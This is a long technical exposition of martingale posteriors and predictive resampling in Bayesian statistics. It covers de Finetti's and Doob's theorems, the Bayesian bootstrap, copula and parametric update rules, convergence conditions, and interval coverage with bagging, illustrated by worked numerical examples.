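De Finetti's representation theorem concerns an infinite exchangeable sequence X₁, X₂, and so on. As Fortini and Petrone state it, the theorem has two parts. First, the empirical distribution of the first n observations, which gives each of them weight 1/n, converges with probability one to a limiting distribution F. This limit is random, because it depends on how the sequence turns out. Second, for any n and any sets A₁, …, Aₙ,

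P(X₁ ∈ A₁, …, Xₙ ∈ Aₙ) = ∫ F(A₁) × … × F(Aₙ) dπ(F)

where π, the probability distribution of the limit F, is the prior. So the prior is a distribution for something that an endless run of data would reveal. Under the coin rule (h + 1)/(n + 2), F is the long-run share of heads, and π is uniform.

Joseph Doob's theorem, from 1949, starts with a prior and a likelihood. Suppose the parameter Θ comes from the prior, the observations are independent given Θ, and different parameter values imply different distributions for the data. Let θ̄_N be the posterior mean after N observations. If Θ has a finite mean, then

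θ̄_N → Θ with probability one as N → ∞

The posterior mean is a martingale, like the coin forecasts. Doob's martingale convergence theorem ensures that it has a limit, and with unlimited data that limit is Θ.

This gives two ways to draw a parameter from the prior. We can draw Θ directly, or simulate Y₁ from the model's first forecast, Y₂ from its forecast given Y₁, and so on, and take the limit of the posterior mean. If we start after n real observations, both methods draw from the posterior instead, so we can sample from it by simulating future observations. The theorem is about data generated by the model, so it holds even if the model describes the real world badly.

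### A thousand simulated observations

Fong and colleagues illustrate this with a normal model. The prior for θ is N(0, 1), and each observation comes from N(θ, 1). After n observations, the posterior mean is their sum divided by n + 1, and the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1). They generate ten observations using θ = 2, which gives a posterior mean of 1.84 and a variance of 1/11.

The forecast for the eleventh observation is N(1.84, 1 + 1/11). Suppose we draw 3.00 from it. The posterior mean then moves one twelfth of the way toward the draw, from 1.84 to 1.84 + 1.16/12 ≈ 1.94. We draw the twelfth observation from N(1.94, 1 + 1/12), update again, and continue for 1,000 steps. The last posterior mean is one draw from the martingale posterior. If we go back to the ten real observations and repeat the process many times, the final means vary around 1.84 with a standard deviation of about 0.30,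 the same as the exact posterior's.

The variances show why this works. The eleventh observation has variance 12/11, and one twelfth of it enters the mean, so the first step contributes

(12/11) × (1/12)² = 1/132 = 1/11 − 1/12

The next step contributes 1/12 − 1/13, and so on. After 1,000 steps, the total is 1/11 − 1/1011, which is about 1% less than the posterior variance of 1/11. Simulating for longer would shrink this gap toward zero.

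We have to update the forecast after every draw. If we drew all 1,000 values from the first forecast, N(1.84, 1 + 1/11), the final mean would have a standard deviation of only 0.03. With updating, a high first draw raises every later forecast, and this feedback produces most of the spread in the final mean.

### Predictive resampling

In that simulation, the likelihood and prior were used only to supply the next forecast. Fong and colleagues therefore drop them and let the analyst specify the forecasts directly. *TabMGP* (2025), which uses a pretrained neural network for the forecasts, lists a predictive rule and a quantity of interest as the two remaining ingredients.

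A loss function ℓ(θ, y) defines the quantity as the value of θ with the lowest average loss over the completed data. Squared error gives the mean, and absolute error gives the median. The loss −log f_θ(y) gives the best-fitting member of a model f_θ, whether or not that model is true.

Given these ingredients, predictive resampling works as follows:

1. Compute the forecast for the next observation from the n real observations.
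2. Draw a value from that forecast.
3. Add the value to the data and update the forecast.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N observations, real and simulated.
5. Find the θ that minimises the average loss over all N, and record it.
6. Return to the n real observations and repeat steps 2 to 5 as many times as there are samples to collect.

The recorded values approximate the martingale posterior, which is their distribution as N goes to infinity. For a finite population such as the town, N is the population size and stopping there involves no approximation. If the rule is a Bayesian posterior predictive and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the procedure returns the ordinary posterior.

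The forecasts must also converge as the simulation continues. One sufficient condition is that the simulated observations are conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.), meaning that, given the past, all future observations have the same distribution. Equivalently, the forecast probability of every event is a martingale.

### The Bayesian bootstrap on three numbers

The simplest rule gives every value in the record, real or simulated, the same probability of coming next. With this rule, predictive resampling is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981.

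Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 6, with a mean of 3. The first simulated value is 1, 2 or 6, each with probability 1/3. If it is 6, the data become 1, 2, 6, 6, the mean rises to 3.75, and the next value is 6 with probability 1/2. If it is 1 or 2, the mean falls to 2.5 or 2.75, respectively. The average of these three possible means is 3, the same as the current mean, so the mean is a martingale.

In the long run, the values 1, 2 and 6 make up shares w₁, w₂ and w₃ of the population. These shares are random and uniformly distributed over all sets of three positive numbers that add up to one. The population mean is w₁ + 2w₂ + 6w₃. Its expected value is 3, and its variance is 7/6, which is the variance of the three data points (14/3) divided by 4. Its standard deviation is about 1.08.

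The same simulated populations also give a posterior for the median. The median is 1 if the value 1 makes up more than half of the population, which has probability 1/4. It is 6 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 1/2. Neither posterior requires choosing a model for the data or a prior for the quantity.

The ordinary bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, begins with the same forecast but never updates it. It draws three values from 1, 2 and 6 with replacement and takes their mean, which has a standard deviation of 1.25. Its spread measures how the estimate would vary over new samples of three, while the Bayesian bootstrap's spread measures uncertainty about the population, given this sample. For the mean, the Bayesian bootstrap's standard deviation is √(n/(n + 1)) times the ordinary bootstrap's, so the two are almost equal with a few hundred observations.

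The Bayesian bootstrap simulates only values that are in the data. The largest value in every completed population is therefore 6, so the method gives no uncertainty about the maximum. It also can't estimate a smooth density.

### One step of the copula update

For smooth densities, Fong and colleagues adapt an update that Hahn, Martin and Walker published in 2018. A copula is a joint distribution for two numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. We get the Gaussian copula by taking two standard normal variables with correlation ρ and converting each to its percentile. Let p_i be the forecast density after i observations, P_i(y) the probability it gives to values below y, and c_ρ the density of the Gaussian copula. The update is

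p_{i+1}(y) = (1 − α_{i+1}) p_i(y) + α_{i+1} c_ρ(P_i(y), P_i(y_{i+1})) p_i(y)

The first term keeps part of the old forecast, and the second adds a bump of weight α_{i+1} near the new observation.

Suppose the starting forecast is N(0, 1), ρ = 0.8, and the first observation is 1. The bump is then the distribution of one normal variable given that the other equals 1, which is N(0.8, 0.36). The first weight is 1/2, so the new forecast is an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0.8, 0.36). The density at 1 rises from 0.24 to 0.44, and the density at −1 falls from 0.24 to 0.12.

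The bump is centred at 0.8 rather than at the observation, which keeps the forecast a martingale. If the first observation comes from N(0, 1), the bump averaged over its possible values has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the expected new forecast is N(0, 1) again. An ordinary kernel density estimate centres each bump on the observation, so the average would have variance 1.36 and the simulated population would spread out without justification.

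Simulating future observations with this rule takes little compute. The update uses the new observation only through its percentile P_i(y_{i+1}), which is uniformly distributed when the observation is drawn from the forecast P_i. The computer can therefore draw a uniform random number at each step without computing the corresponding observation. For several variables, the update multiplies one copula term per variable, using each variable's percentile given the earlier variables, and the computation grows linearly with the number of variables.

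The correlation ρ controls smoothness. As it approaches 1, the bumps become spikes and, with weights of 1/i, the rule turns into the Bayesian bootstrap. The weights control how much uncertainty the simulation produces. Fong, Holmes and Walker use

α_i = (2 − 1/i)/(i + 1)

which is 0.5 for the first observation, 0.17 for the tenth and 0.02 for the hundredth.

### Results and computing times

Fong and colleagues compared the copula method mainly with a Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian model that builds a density from an unlimited number of normal curves. Sampling from its posterior usually requires Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a long random walk through parameter values in which successive samples are correlated. Predictive resampling gives independent samples, which a computer can generate in parallel.

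They first simulated 50 and then 200 observations from a mixture of two normal distributions. The two methods gave similar densities with similar 95% bands, which contained most of the true density and narrowed with more data. The results are similar partly because they chose the mixture model's settings to match the smoothness of the copula estimate. Extending each data set by 5,000 simulated values was enough for the density to stop changing.

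On the measured velocities of 82 galaxies, the methods again gave comparable bands but differed somewhat on the number of peaks, with the copula method favouring four and the mixture model five. For 1,000 posterior samples, the copula method took 2.5 seconds and MCMC took 25. On 111 daily measurements of ozone and solar radiation in New York, the copula method took about 11 seconds and MCMC about 4 minutes.

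These comparisons slightly favor the copula method, because it ran on a graphics card while MCMC ran on an ordinary processor, and the times exclude 10 to 20 seconds of compilation. For the galaxy data, including compilation would remove most of its speed advantage.

Fong, Holmes and Walker also tested forecasts on held-out data. The copula method had the best log score on all four density-estimation data sets, which had 13 to 32 variables. On eight regression and classification data sets, it was best on four, a Gaussian process on three, and a linear model on one. These tests score the forecast fitted to the real data, before any resampling. They are good evidence that the copula rule forecasts well, but they don't test the uncertainty produced by the simulated futures.

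### Parametric rules

A predictive rule can also use a familiar model with a single estimate plugged in. Fong and Yiu (2024), in *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors*, study rules of this kind. They draw Y_N from the model at the current estimate θ_{N−1} and then update

θ_N = θ_{N−1} + (1/N) × s(θ_{N−1}, Y_N)/I(θ_{N−1})

Here s(θ, y) is the score function, the derivative of log p_θ(y) with respect to θ, which is different from a scoring rule for forecasts. It gives the direction in which θ should move to make y more probable. I(θ) is the Fisher information, the expected square of s. The score function has mean zero when y comes from p_θ. Each simulated value comes from the model at the current estimate, so the estimates are a martingale without any prior.

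For a normal model with variance 1, s/I is Y_N − θ_{N−1}, and the update computes a running average. Starting from ten observations, the variance of the final value is 1/11² + 1/12² + …, about 0.095. Ordinary Bayes with a flat prior gives 0.100. The plug-in value is smaller because the plug-in forecast has variance 1, while the Bayesian forecast after ten observations has variance 1 + 1/10, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimate. Fong and Yiu cite an observation by Blake Moya and Stephen Walker that the two posterior variances differ by a term of order 1/n², so the gap shrinks quickly as n grows.

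Fong and Yiu's main practical contribution is a way to shorten the simulation. They proved that, after enough simulated observations, the remaining change in the estimate is approximately normal with a variance they can calculate, so they stop early and add one draw from that normal distribution. In a test with ten real observations from an exponential distribution, they stopped at 30 observations in total. Without the normal draw, the posterior was visibly too narrow, because about a third of its variance comes from later steps. With the draw, it was very close to the result of simulating up to 20,000 observations, and it took less than a millisecond instead of 6.4 seconds. Applying the normal approximation directly to the ten real observations missed the posterior's skewness.

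They also analysed a trial of 2,139 patients with HIV, using a regression with heavy-tailed errors. MCMC took 132.4 seconds, predictive resampling with 50,000 simulated patients took 14.4 seconds, and the shortcut with 100 simulated patients took 0.03 seconds. The shortcut gave almost the same posterior as ordinary Bayes with weak priors. But with 2,139 real patients, 100 simulated ones account for less than 5% of the posterior variance and the rest comes from the normal draw, so the speed for a sample this large comes mostly from a good normal approximation.

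Other work varies the rule or the kind of data. Cui and Walker (2025), in *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions*, also build their martingales from score functions. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) treats distributions of directions on a sphere and lists earlier extensions to quantile regression and finite mixtures. Yung, Lee and Fong (2025), in *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes*, propose a moment-based version. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) estimates the rate at which events occur when that rate is itself random.

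### Time series and regression

When observations depend on each other, the analyst first has to decide what is missing. Fong and colleagues give the example of a hierarchical model, where each observation has its own hidden mean and the analyst wants to know how those means are distributed. Infinitely many hidden means would determine that distribution, so the simulation should generate means instead of observations. Fong and colleagues left time series for later work, and Moya and Walker addressed them in Statistical Science's *Special Issue on Contemporary Bayesian Prediction* (2025).

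For a time series, the missing data are the future values of the series. In a model where each value is θ times the previous one plus noise, if the current estimate of θ is 0.6 and the last value was 2, the forecast is centred on 1.2. If we then draw 1.7, the forecast error is 0.5. If the squares of the values used as predictors so far add up to 40, least squares raises the estimate by 2 × 0.5/(40 + 4), or about 0.02. Before the draw, the error had mean zero, and the factor that multiplies it, 2/44, depends only on past values, so the estimate is again a martingale.

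In regression, each simulated outcome needs covariates, such as a new patient's age and weight. *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression* (2026) notes that analysts usually draw these from the observed covariates. A martingale posterior for the coefficients can depend on how future covariates arise, whereas an ordinary Bayesian posterior doesn't under standard assumptions.

### Recursive least squares

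*Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of the score-based updates. They need a carefully chosen learning rate, and the estimate they give usually depends on the order of the data. Analysts therefore tend to compute the starting estimate by another method and use the updates only for the simulation.

Recursive least squares is an old method for updating a regression one observation at a time. Let β be the vector of coefficients, x the covariates and V a matrix that shrinks as data accumulate. Each new observation changes them as follows:

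βₙ = βₙ₋₁ + aₙVₙ₋₁xₙ(yₙ − xₙᵀβₙ₋₁)

Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ − aₙVₙ₋₁xₙxₙᵀVₙ₋₁

where aₙ = 1/(1 + xₙᵀVₙ₋₁xₙ). The result is always the ridge regression estimate for the data so far, in whatever order they arrived. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

With a single covariate that always equals 1, and starting values β₀ = 0 and V₀ = 1, this reproduces the normal example. After ten observations V is 1/11, so a is 11/12, and the estimate moves by 11/12 × 1/11 = 1/12 of the surprise. If the forecast variance is σ²/a, the simulated eleventh observation has variance 12/11, as before. Agnoletto and colleagues prove that normal forecasts with this variance always give the same posterior as the standard Bayesian linear model. If the forecast variance is held constant at σ², the posterior is somewhat too narrow, as in the comparison of 0.095 with 0.100. In a simulation with 150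 observations and 50 covariates, the constant variance made the intervals about 7% narrower.

The analyst can choose the shape of the forecasts separately. Heavy-tailed forecasts, for example, change only the posterior around the estimate, not the estimate itself. This is convenient, but an outlier therefore pulls the estimate as far as it would in ordinary ridge regression.

Once the future covariates are fixed, the final coefficients are βₙ plus a weighted sum of independent random errors. The weights don't depend on the simulated outcomes, so the computer calculates them once and reuses them for every sample, which made the simulation about 80 times faster. Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson extend the data to ten times their original size and add a normal draw for the remaining tenth of the variance.

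They tested the method on simulated data with 15 covariates, smooth nonlinear effects that add together, and heavy-tailed errors. The table gives averages for data sets of 1,500 observations. BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) is a flexible method that also allows covariates to interact.

| Method | Mean squared error | Width of 95% interval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, heavy-tailed forecasts | 0.119 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
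| Least squares, normal forecasts | 0.122 | 1.33 | 1.7 |
| Bayesian model with heavy-tailed likelihood | 0.100 | 1.30 | 76.7 |
| BART | 0.679 | 3.34 | 426 |

The ordinary Bayesian model was more accurate, but it took nearly 40 times as long. The comparison puts BART at a disadvantage, because BART can model interactions and the true function had none.

They also used the method on blood fat measurements from 119 participants in a US health survey. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.263, compared with 0.249 for the Bayesian version, and it took 0.11 seconds instead of 6.68. With only 36 people held out, the difference in accuracy means little. The method doesn't extend to some common regression models, such as logistic regression, which has no closed-form least squares estimate.

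### Forecasts that nobody checks

Fong and colleagues write that their forecasts are "for parameter inference, and not for forecasting future observations". Dawid also recommended specifying one-step-ahead predictions, but he did so because he saw forecasting as the main task of statistics. Predictive resampling does not include a check of how well the rule has forecast so far.

A rule that forecasts badly can still be useful for inference. The Bayesian bootstrap's log score becomes infinitely bad as soon as a new value such as 3.5 appears, but its posterior for the population mean is still quite sensible. With the sticky coin, the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) forecasts poorly, but this can't be seen from the posterior. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior is Beta(51, 51), the same as for a fair coin with those counts.

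The algorithm needs a forecast for every simulated history, so even a perfect record of forecasts would not be enough to run it. Dawid and Vovk's two forecasters, who see an endless string of 4s, have the same record after the first step. But if we stop the string and simulate onwards, the long-run mean is 0 under the rule that links each value to the previous one and 2 under the rule that treats the values as independent. Predictive resampling therefore depends on a difference that the weak prequential principle requires an assessor to ignore.

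Researchers use sequential scores to tune their rules. Fong and colleagues choose the copula's ρ to give the best accumulated log score on the real data, averaged over ten random orders because the rule depends on order. They reason that a rule that forecasts each real observation well from the earlier ones is a better guide to the observations still missing. Fong and Yiu suggest the same criterion for choosing how heavy the error tails should be, though they fix the value in their own example.

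Agnoletto and colleagues found the accumulated score numerically unstable when they tried to optimise it. They instead forecast each observation from all the others and add up the log scores. This is equivalent to averaging the score of the last forecast over every possible order of the data, so the early forecasts no longer count. It also requires no refitting, because the forecast of observation i without its own help is

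yᵢ − (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβₙ)/(1 − xᵢᵀVₙxᵢ)

For the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with no penalty, the fitted mean is 3 and V is 1/3. The formula gives a prediction of 6 − 3/(2/3) = 1.5 for the last number, which is the mean of 1 and 2. Strictly speaking, this is cross-validation and no longer prequential.

Tuning for forecasts doesn't ensure that the posterior has the right width. Hahn, Martin and Walker had suggested copula weights of 1/(i + 1). Fong and colleagues found that these weights estimated the density well but gave too little uncertainty in predictive resampling. They therefore used a theoretical argument to choose weights about twice as large, and used the score only to choose ρ. Tuning also adds uncertainty, which these methods usually ignore. Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson keep the tuned values fixed throughout the simulation, so their posterior omits uncertainty about those values, although they note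 that a prior on them would include it.

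## When martingale posteriors are well defined and calibrated

Predictive resampling always returns a result because it stops after N steps, whether or not the simulation has converged. Suppose an analyst has ten observations and forecasts each new value with a normal distribution whose mean is the previous value and whose variance is 1. The simulated population is then a random walk, and its mean has a standard deviation of about 18 after 1,000 steps and about 180 after 100,000, so the supposed posterior depends mostly on when the analyst stops. A usable rule must produce simulated populations that converge and specify enough about future observations to determine the result. Even a rule that meets both conditions may give intervals that are too narrow.

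### Rules whose simulations converge

The usual condition is that the observations be c.i.d. For every set A and every k > n, this requires

P(X_k ∈ A | X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(Xₙ₊₁ ∈ A | X₁, …, Xₙ)

The random walk fails even though its forecasts for one and ten steps ahead have the same mean, because their variances are 1 and 10, respectively.

Berti, Dreassi and colleagues describe a one-step check in *A Predictive Approach to Bayesian Nonparametrics*. The analyst draws y from the current forecast, updates the rule with y, and draws z from the new forecast. The sequence is c.i.d. if, after every history, z has the same distribution as y when averaged over the possible values of y. An analyst can test any forecaster for this property by simulation, as researchers have done with language models.

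Convergence follows because the forecast probability of any event is then a martingale that stays between 0 and 1. The expected squares of its changes sum to at most 1/4, so changes of 0.1 or more happen at most 25 times on average, however long the simulation runs. The forecast probability of any set converges, and the share of simulated values in that set converges to the same limit. This limit differs from one simulated future to the next, and the current forecast probability is the average of these limits over the simulated futures.

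A sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is c.i.d. and stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same if we start watching later. Exchangeable rules are hard to construct directly because the forecasts must ignore the order of past values and give the next two values the same joint probability in either order. Dropping stationarity allows many more rules, but their forecasts may depend on the order of the data.

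One of Berti and colleagues' examples gives each observation less weight as it ages. For a coin, suppose the forecast of heads starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. If p is the current forecast, the expected next one is

0.9p + 0.1 × p = p

so the tosses are c.i.d. But five heads followed by five tails lead to a forecast of 0.42, while five tails followed by five heads lead to 0.58. This is reasonable only if the order is meaningful and recent tosses are more informative.

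The same rule also shows that a forecast can converge to an unreasonable limit. Every toss moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards 0 or 1, so it can settle only at 0 or 1. After the five heads and five tails, the martingale posterior gives probability 0.42 to a coin that always lands heads and 0.58 to one that always lands tails. It therefore rules out a coin that can land both ways, even though this coin has already done so.

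### Rules that are almost c.i.d.

Many convenient rules fail the c.i.d. condition slightly. In the plug-in normal rule that Fong and Yiu study, the estimates are a martingale but the forecasts are not. After ten observations with mean θ₁₀, the forecast for the eleventh is N(θ₁₀, 1). The eleventh observation shifts the estimate by a random amount with variance 1/121. Given the first ten observations, the twelfth therefore has variance 1 + 1/121, and the variance of later observations rises towards about 1.095.

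*Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, by Marco Battiston and Lorenzo Cappello, relaxes the condition to cover such cases. Given the first n observations, let ξₙ be an upper limit on how much the forecasts for observations n + 1 and n + 2 can differ in the probability they give to any event. If the expected sum of the ξₙ is finite, the forecasts still converge, and the distant part of the sequence behaves like an exchangeable one. For the plug-in normal rule, ξₙ can be 1.5/(n + 1)². From the tenth observation onwards, these limits add up to about 0.14, so the condition holds.

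Under the weaker condition, the current forecast need not equal the average of the possible limits. For example, the plug-in rule forecasts the next value with variance 1, but the average of the populations it simulates has variance 1.095. Battiston and Cappello prove that forecasts for observations further and further ahead approach this average.

Kernel density estimates benefit most from the relaxation. They are never c.i.d. unless the bumps on the observations shrink to spikes, because otherwise the simulated population spreads out. Battiston and Cappello prove that this spreading stays under control if the width of the bumps shrinks as fast as e^(−n). At that rate, ten more observations reduce the width by a factor of 22,000, so the rule soon becomes almost the same as the Bayesian bootstrap. Widths that shrink like a power of n, as is usual in density estimation, don't meet this condition.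 But the condition is only sufficient, so slower rates may also work, and the analyst can still use wider bumps for the final estimate. Battiston and Cappello don't know whether the limiting distribution has a density, which matters if the method is used to estimate one.

### What the next forecast leaves open

Convergence doesn't fix which distribution the simulation converges to. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Predictive Coherence and the Moment Hierarchy*, study this for exchangeable coin tosses. If the current forecast of heads is m, the martingale condition implies only that the long-run share of heads, θ, has mean m. The probability of two tails in a row is

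E[(1 − θ)²] = (1 − m)² + Var(θ)

so it also depends on the variance of θ. A run of k tails depends on the first k moments. For a given m, the probability of such a run can lie anywhere from (1 − m)^k, if θ is certainly m, to 1 − m, if the coin always lands the same way.

The following table compares four distributions for θ, all of which forecast heads with probability 1/2 on the next toss.

| Distribution of θ | Two tails in a row | Ten tails in a row | Forecast of heads after one tail |
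|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.262 | 0.005 | 0.476 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.333 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

An analyst can remove the ambiguity by specifying how to update the forecast, as the last column also shows. The probability of two tails is 1/2 times the probability of a tail after one tail, so the update rule determines it. The first toss moves the forecast 1/3 of the way towards the outcome under Beta(1, 1), but only 1/21 of the way under Beta(10, 10).

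For any kind of data, a full predictive distribution after every possible history determines exactly one probability law. This follows from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which extends the chain rule to infinite sequences. *A Probabilistic View on Predictive Constructions for Bayesian Learning* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2025) bases the predictive approach on this theorem. The non-uniqueness affects an analyst who specifies only a mean for the next observation and requires the means to form a martingale. It doesn't affect the bootstrap, copula or plug-in rules, because predictive resampling needs full predictive distributions to run.

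Polson and Zantedeschi acknowledge that many practical constructions specify enough to fix the conditional distribution of θ. They prove that this distribution is fixed exactly when the forecasts for every horizon are. One example is an update in which the nth toss moves the forecast a fraction 1/(n + c) of the way towards the outcome. With a starting forecast of θ₀, this reproduces Bayesian updating from a Beta(cθ₀, c(1 − θ₀)) prior. Another example is Hill's rule for binary data, which forecasts heads with probability (h + ½)/(n + 1) after h heads in n tosses and corresponds to a Beta(½, ½) prior. For other update weights, the distribution of θ may have no formula, but the analyst can approximate it by simulation.

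Ignoring the variance of θ matters most with little data. After two heads in five tosses, Hill's rule gives four tails in a row a probability of 0.186. Treating the four tosses as independent, each with the current 7/12 probability of tails, gives 0.116. For a fixed number of future tosses, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tosses observed. After 100 tosses of a roughly fair coin, the variance of θ is about 0.0025, so the probability of two tails in a row is about 0.2525, compared with 0.25 under independence.

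Polson and Zantedeschi also state that the Bayesian forecast of several tosses has a lower expected score than the plug-in forecast for every true θ. Their argument supports this only on average over the prior. For example, before any tosses of a fair coin, a plug-in forecaster who starts at 1/2 gives every pair of outcomes its correct probability of 1/4, but a Bayesian forecaster with a uniform prior does not.

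Their formula for two tails also requires exchangeability, because the c.i.d. condition gives every future toss the same probability of tails but doesn't give every pair of future tosses the same probability of two tails. Under the rule that moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome, a forecaster at 0.5 gives two tails on the next two tosses a probability of 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. For two tosses in the distant future, the probability is close to 0.5, because by then each simulated sequence has become nearly all heads or nearly all tails.

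The forecasters in the table have the same one-step-ahead score on the first toss but different scores from the second toss on, so these scores can help to choose between them.

### Where the error in a martingale posterior comes from

A well-defined posterior can still be overconfident. Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, examine this by splitting the error into three parts. Let T be the quantity of interest, such as a mean, and P₀ the true distribution. Let P_N be the completed data set of N real and simulated values, and Fₙ the population that would result if the simulation never stopped. Finally, let F* be the distribution that Fₙ approaches as the number of real observations grows. Then

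T(P_N) − T(P₀) = [T(P_N) − T(Fₙ)] + [T(Fₙ) − T(F*)] + [T(F*) − T(P₀)]

The first bracket is the error from stopping early, which the analyst can reduce by simulating longer. Wang and colleagues find that N should be large compared with n^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 real observations. The second bracket varies with both the real data and the simulated future. The last is a bias that no amount of data removes. It is zero whenever the rule gets T right in the long run, even if it gets the rest of the distribution wrong. For example, a normal rule with the wrong variance can still give the correct mean.

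Trouble with coverage can arise in the second bracket even when the permanent bias is zero. The simulated futures determine the width of the posterior, while the real data determine how far its centre typically falls from its target. Nothing in the martingale condition makes these two variations equal. Let V_sim be the variance that the simulation produces and V_data the variance of the centre over repeated data sets. In large samples, a nominal 95% interval then has coverage

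2Φ(1.96 × √(V_sim/V_data)) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the data have variance 4, but the rule always simulates from a normal distribution with variance 1 around the current mean. With 100 observations, the sample mean has a standard deviation of 2/√100 = 0.2 over repeated data sets, but the posterior has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. A 95% interval therefore extends about 0.196 either side of the sample mean and covers the true mean with probability 2Φ(0.98) − 1, or about 67%. More data won't help, because both variances shrink at the same rate and their ratio stays at 1/4. If the data had variance 1/4 instead, the same rule would give intervals twice as wide as necessary.

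Wang and colleagues tested a milder version, in which the rule used half the sample variance. The formula predicts 83% coverage. Coverage in their simulations ranged from 77% to 86%, with 200 data sets for each of several sample sizes and distributions.

### When coverage is right

When the model is correct, Fong and Yiu proved that their plug-in martingale posterior is approximately normal in large samples. Its mean is the starting estimate θₙ, and its variance is 1/(n × I), where I is the Fisher information at the true parameter. Under standard conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate has the same variance over repeated data sets. Starting the simulation from that estimate therefore gives intervals with the correct coverage, as ordinary Bayesian inference does in the same setting.

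The result depends on dividing each update by the Fisher information, which gives the posterior its correct width, and on starting from an efficient estimate. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood and prior determine the centre and the width together. Here the analyst can choose them separately, and can combine them badly even when the model is correct. For example, if the data are N(μ, 1) and the analyst starts from the sample median instead of the mean, the median's variance is about 1.57/n, but the simulation still produces a variance of 1/n, so coverage falls to 88%.

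If the model is wrong, Fong and Yiu suggest changing the update size from 1/N to a/N, which multiplies the posterior's standard deviation by a. In the example with variance 4, a = 2 restores 95% coverage. With several parameters, a can be a matrix that corrects each direction separately. This is more flexible than the single learning rate of a Gibbs posterior, but the analyst must know or estimate how much the starting estimate would vary over repeated data sets.

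### Bagging and its costs

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require this variance as an input. They draw n observations with replacement from the real data, as in the ordinary bootstrap, and run predictive resampling from that artificial data set. They repeat this many times and pool the results. In their main experiments they simulate 20 futures from each of 50 data sets, instead of 1,000 futures from the real one. The number of simulated values stays the same, but the analyst has to fit the starting model 50 times.

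The starting points now vary roughly as they would over repeated samples, so the bagged posterior has variance V_data + V_sim. In the example with variance 4 and 100 observations, its standard deviation is √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.22, and coverage rises from 67% to about 97%. Because the bagged variance is at least V_data, nominal 95% intervals cover the rule's long-run target at least 95% of the time in large samples. The drawback is that intervals can be too wide, and this is worst when the original intervals were already right. The variance then doubles, which makes the intervals about 41% wider, and nominal 95% intervals cover about 99.4% of the time.

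A harder test used a regression with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. The rule assumed a noise variance of 1, but the true variance rose to 5 whenever the first covariate was more than one standard deviation from its mean, which happened in about a third of cases. The table gives results for the nonzero coefficients over 80 data sets, with a ridge estimate as the starting point.

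| Method | Coverage, constant noise | Average width | Coverage, changing noise | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale posterior | 90.5% | 0.72 | 78.5% | 0.72 |
| Exact Bayesian posterior | 90.5% | 0.73 | 78.7% | 0.73 |
| Bagged martingale posterior | 91.4% | 2.77 | 92.4% | 2.84 |

The exact Bayesian posterior undercovers just as badly, so the problem comes from the assumption about the noise, not from simulating futures. Bagging corrects most of the undercoverage but makes the intervals nearly four times as wide. With constant noise, that extra width adds less than one percentage point of coverage. The bagged intervals always contained zero for the 150 coefficients that were truly zero.

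The large-sample theory predicts a much smaller increase in width. The difference is probably because a bootstrap sample of 250 contains only about 158 distinct observations, fewer than the 200 coefficients to estimate. A starting estimate that favoured coefficients near zero reduced the problem. With changing noise, bagging raised its coverage from 70.2% to 94.7% and made the intervals about two and a half times as wide. For this version, bagging the martingale posterior took 28 seconds, compared with about 23 minutes for bagging the corresponding Bayesian posterior, which needs MCMC for every artificial data set.

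Bagging can't correct an off-centre estimate. Wang and colleagues tested an existing martingale posterior for quantiles on skewed data. For the 75th percentile, its nominal 95% intervals had coverage between 32.5% and 44.5%, and bagging raised this to between 81% and 92.5%. The posterior mean was 0.24 too high with 100 observations and still 0.07 too high with 2,000. They measured coverage of the value the posterior should eventually converge to, so these failures don't include any permanent bias in the rule.

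### Coverage from a predictive point of view

Coverage measures how often a posterior's regions contain the true value, so it has the same limits outside simulations as other standards of posterior recovery. When Wang and colleagues reanalysed the HIV trial that Fong and Yiu had used, the bagged regions for two treatment effects contained the ordinary ones, but the true effects are unknown, so nobody can check whether either set of regions contained them. Coverage also averages over data sets that did not occur, so it conflicts with the weak prequential principle, as significance levels do.

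An analyst who puts prediction first can still use coverage when people will eventually observe the target. The polling firm's interval for the share of 10,000 voters who support a bridge is a forecast of a referendum result. If the firm publishes such intervals for many towns, it can count how often they contain the outcome. Coverage is harder to check for the mean of an infinite population. An interval for that mean is nearly a prediction interval for the average of the next 10,000 observations, but each check requires 10,000 observations.

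One-step-ahead forecasts provide much faster checks, which sometimes reveal the same fault. When the data have variance 4, the unit-variance rule's 95% interval for the next observation also has coverage of about 67%. After 100 forecasts, about 33 outcomes will fall outside their intervals instead of 5. The rule's log score is also about 0.8 nats per observation worse than that of a rule with the correct variance. The analyst can find and correct the fault without knowing the true mean.

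Good one-step-ahead forecasts don't guarantee good coverage of a parameter. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) prove in *Bayes with No Shame* that several standards for predictive systems are logically separate. For example, a method can have low expected loss but fail to meet the standard for coverage of the next observation, or the reverse.

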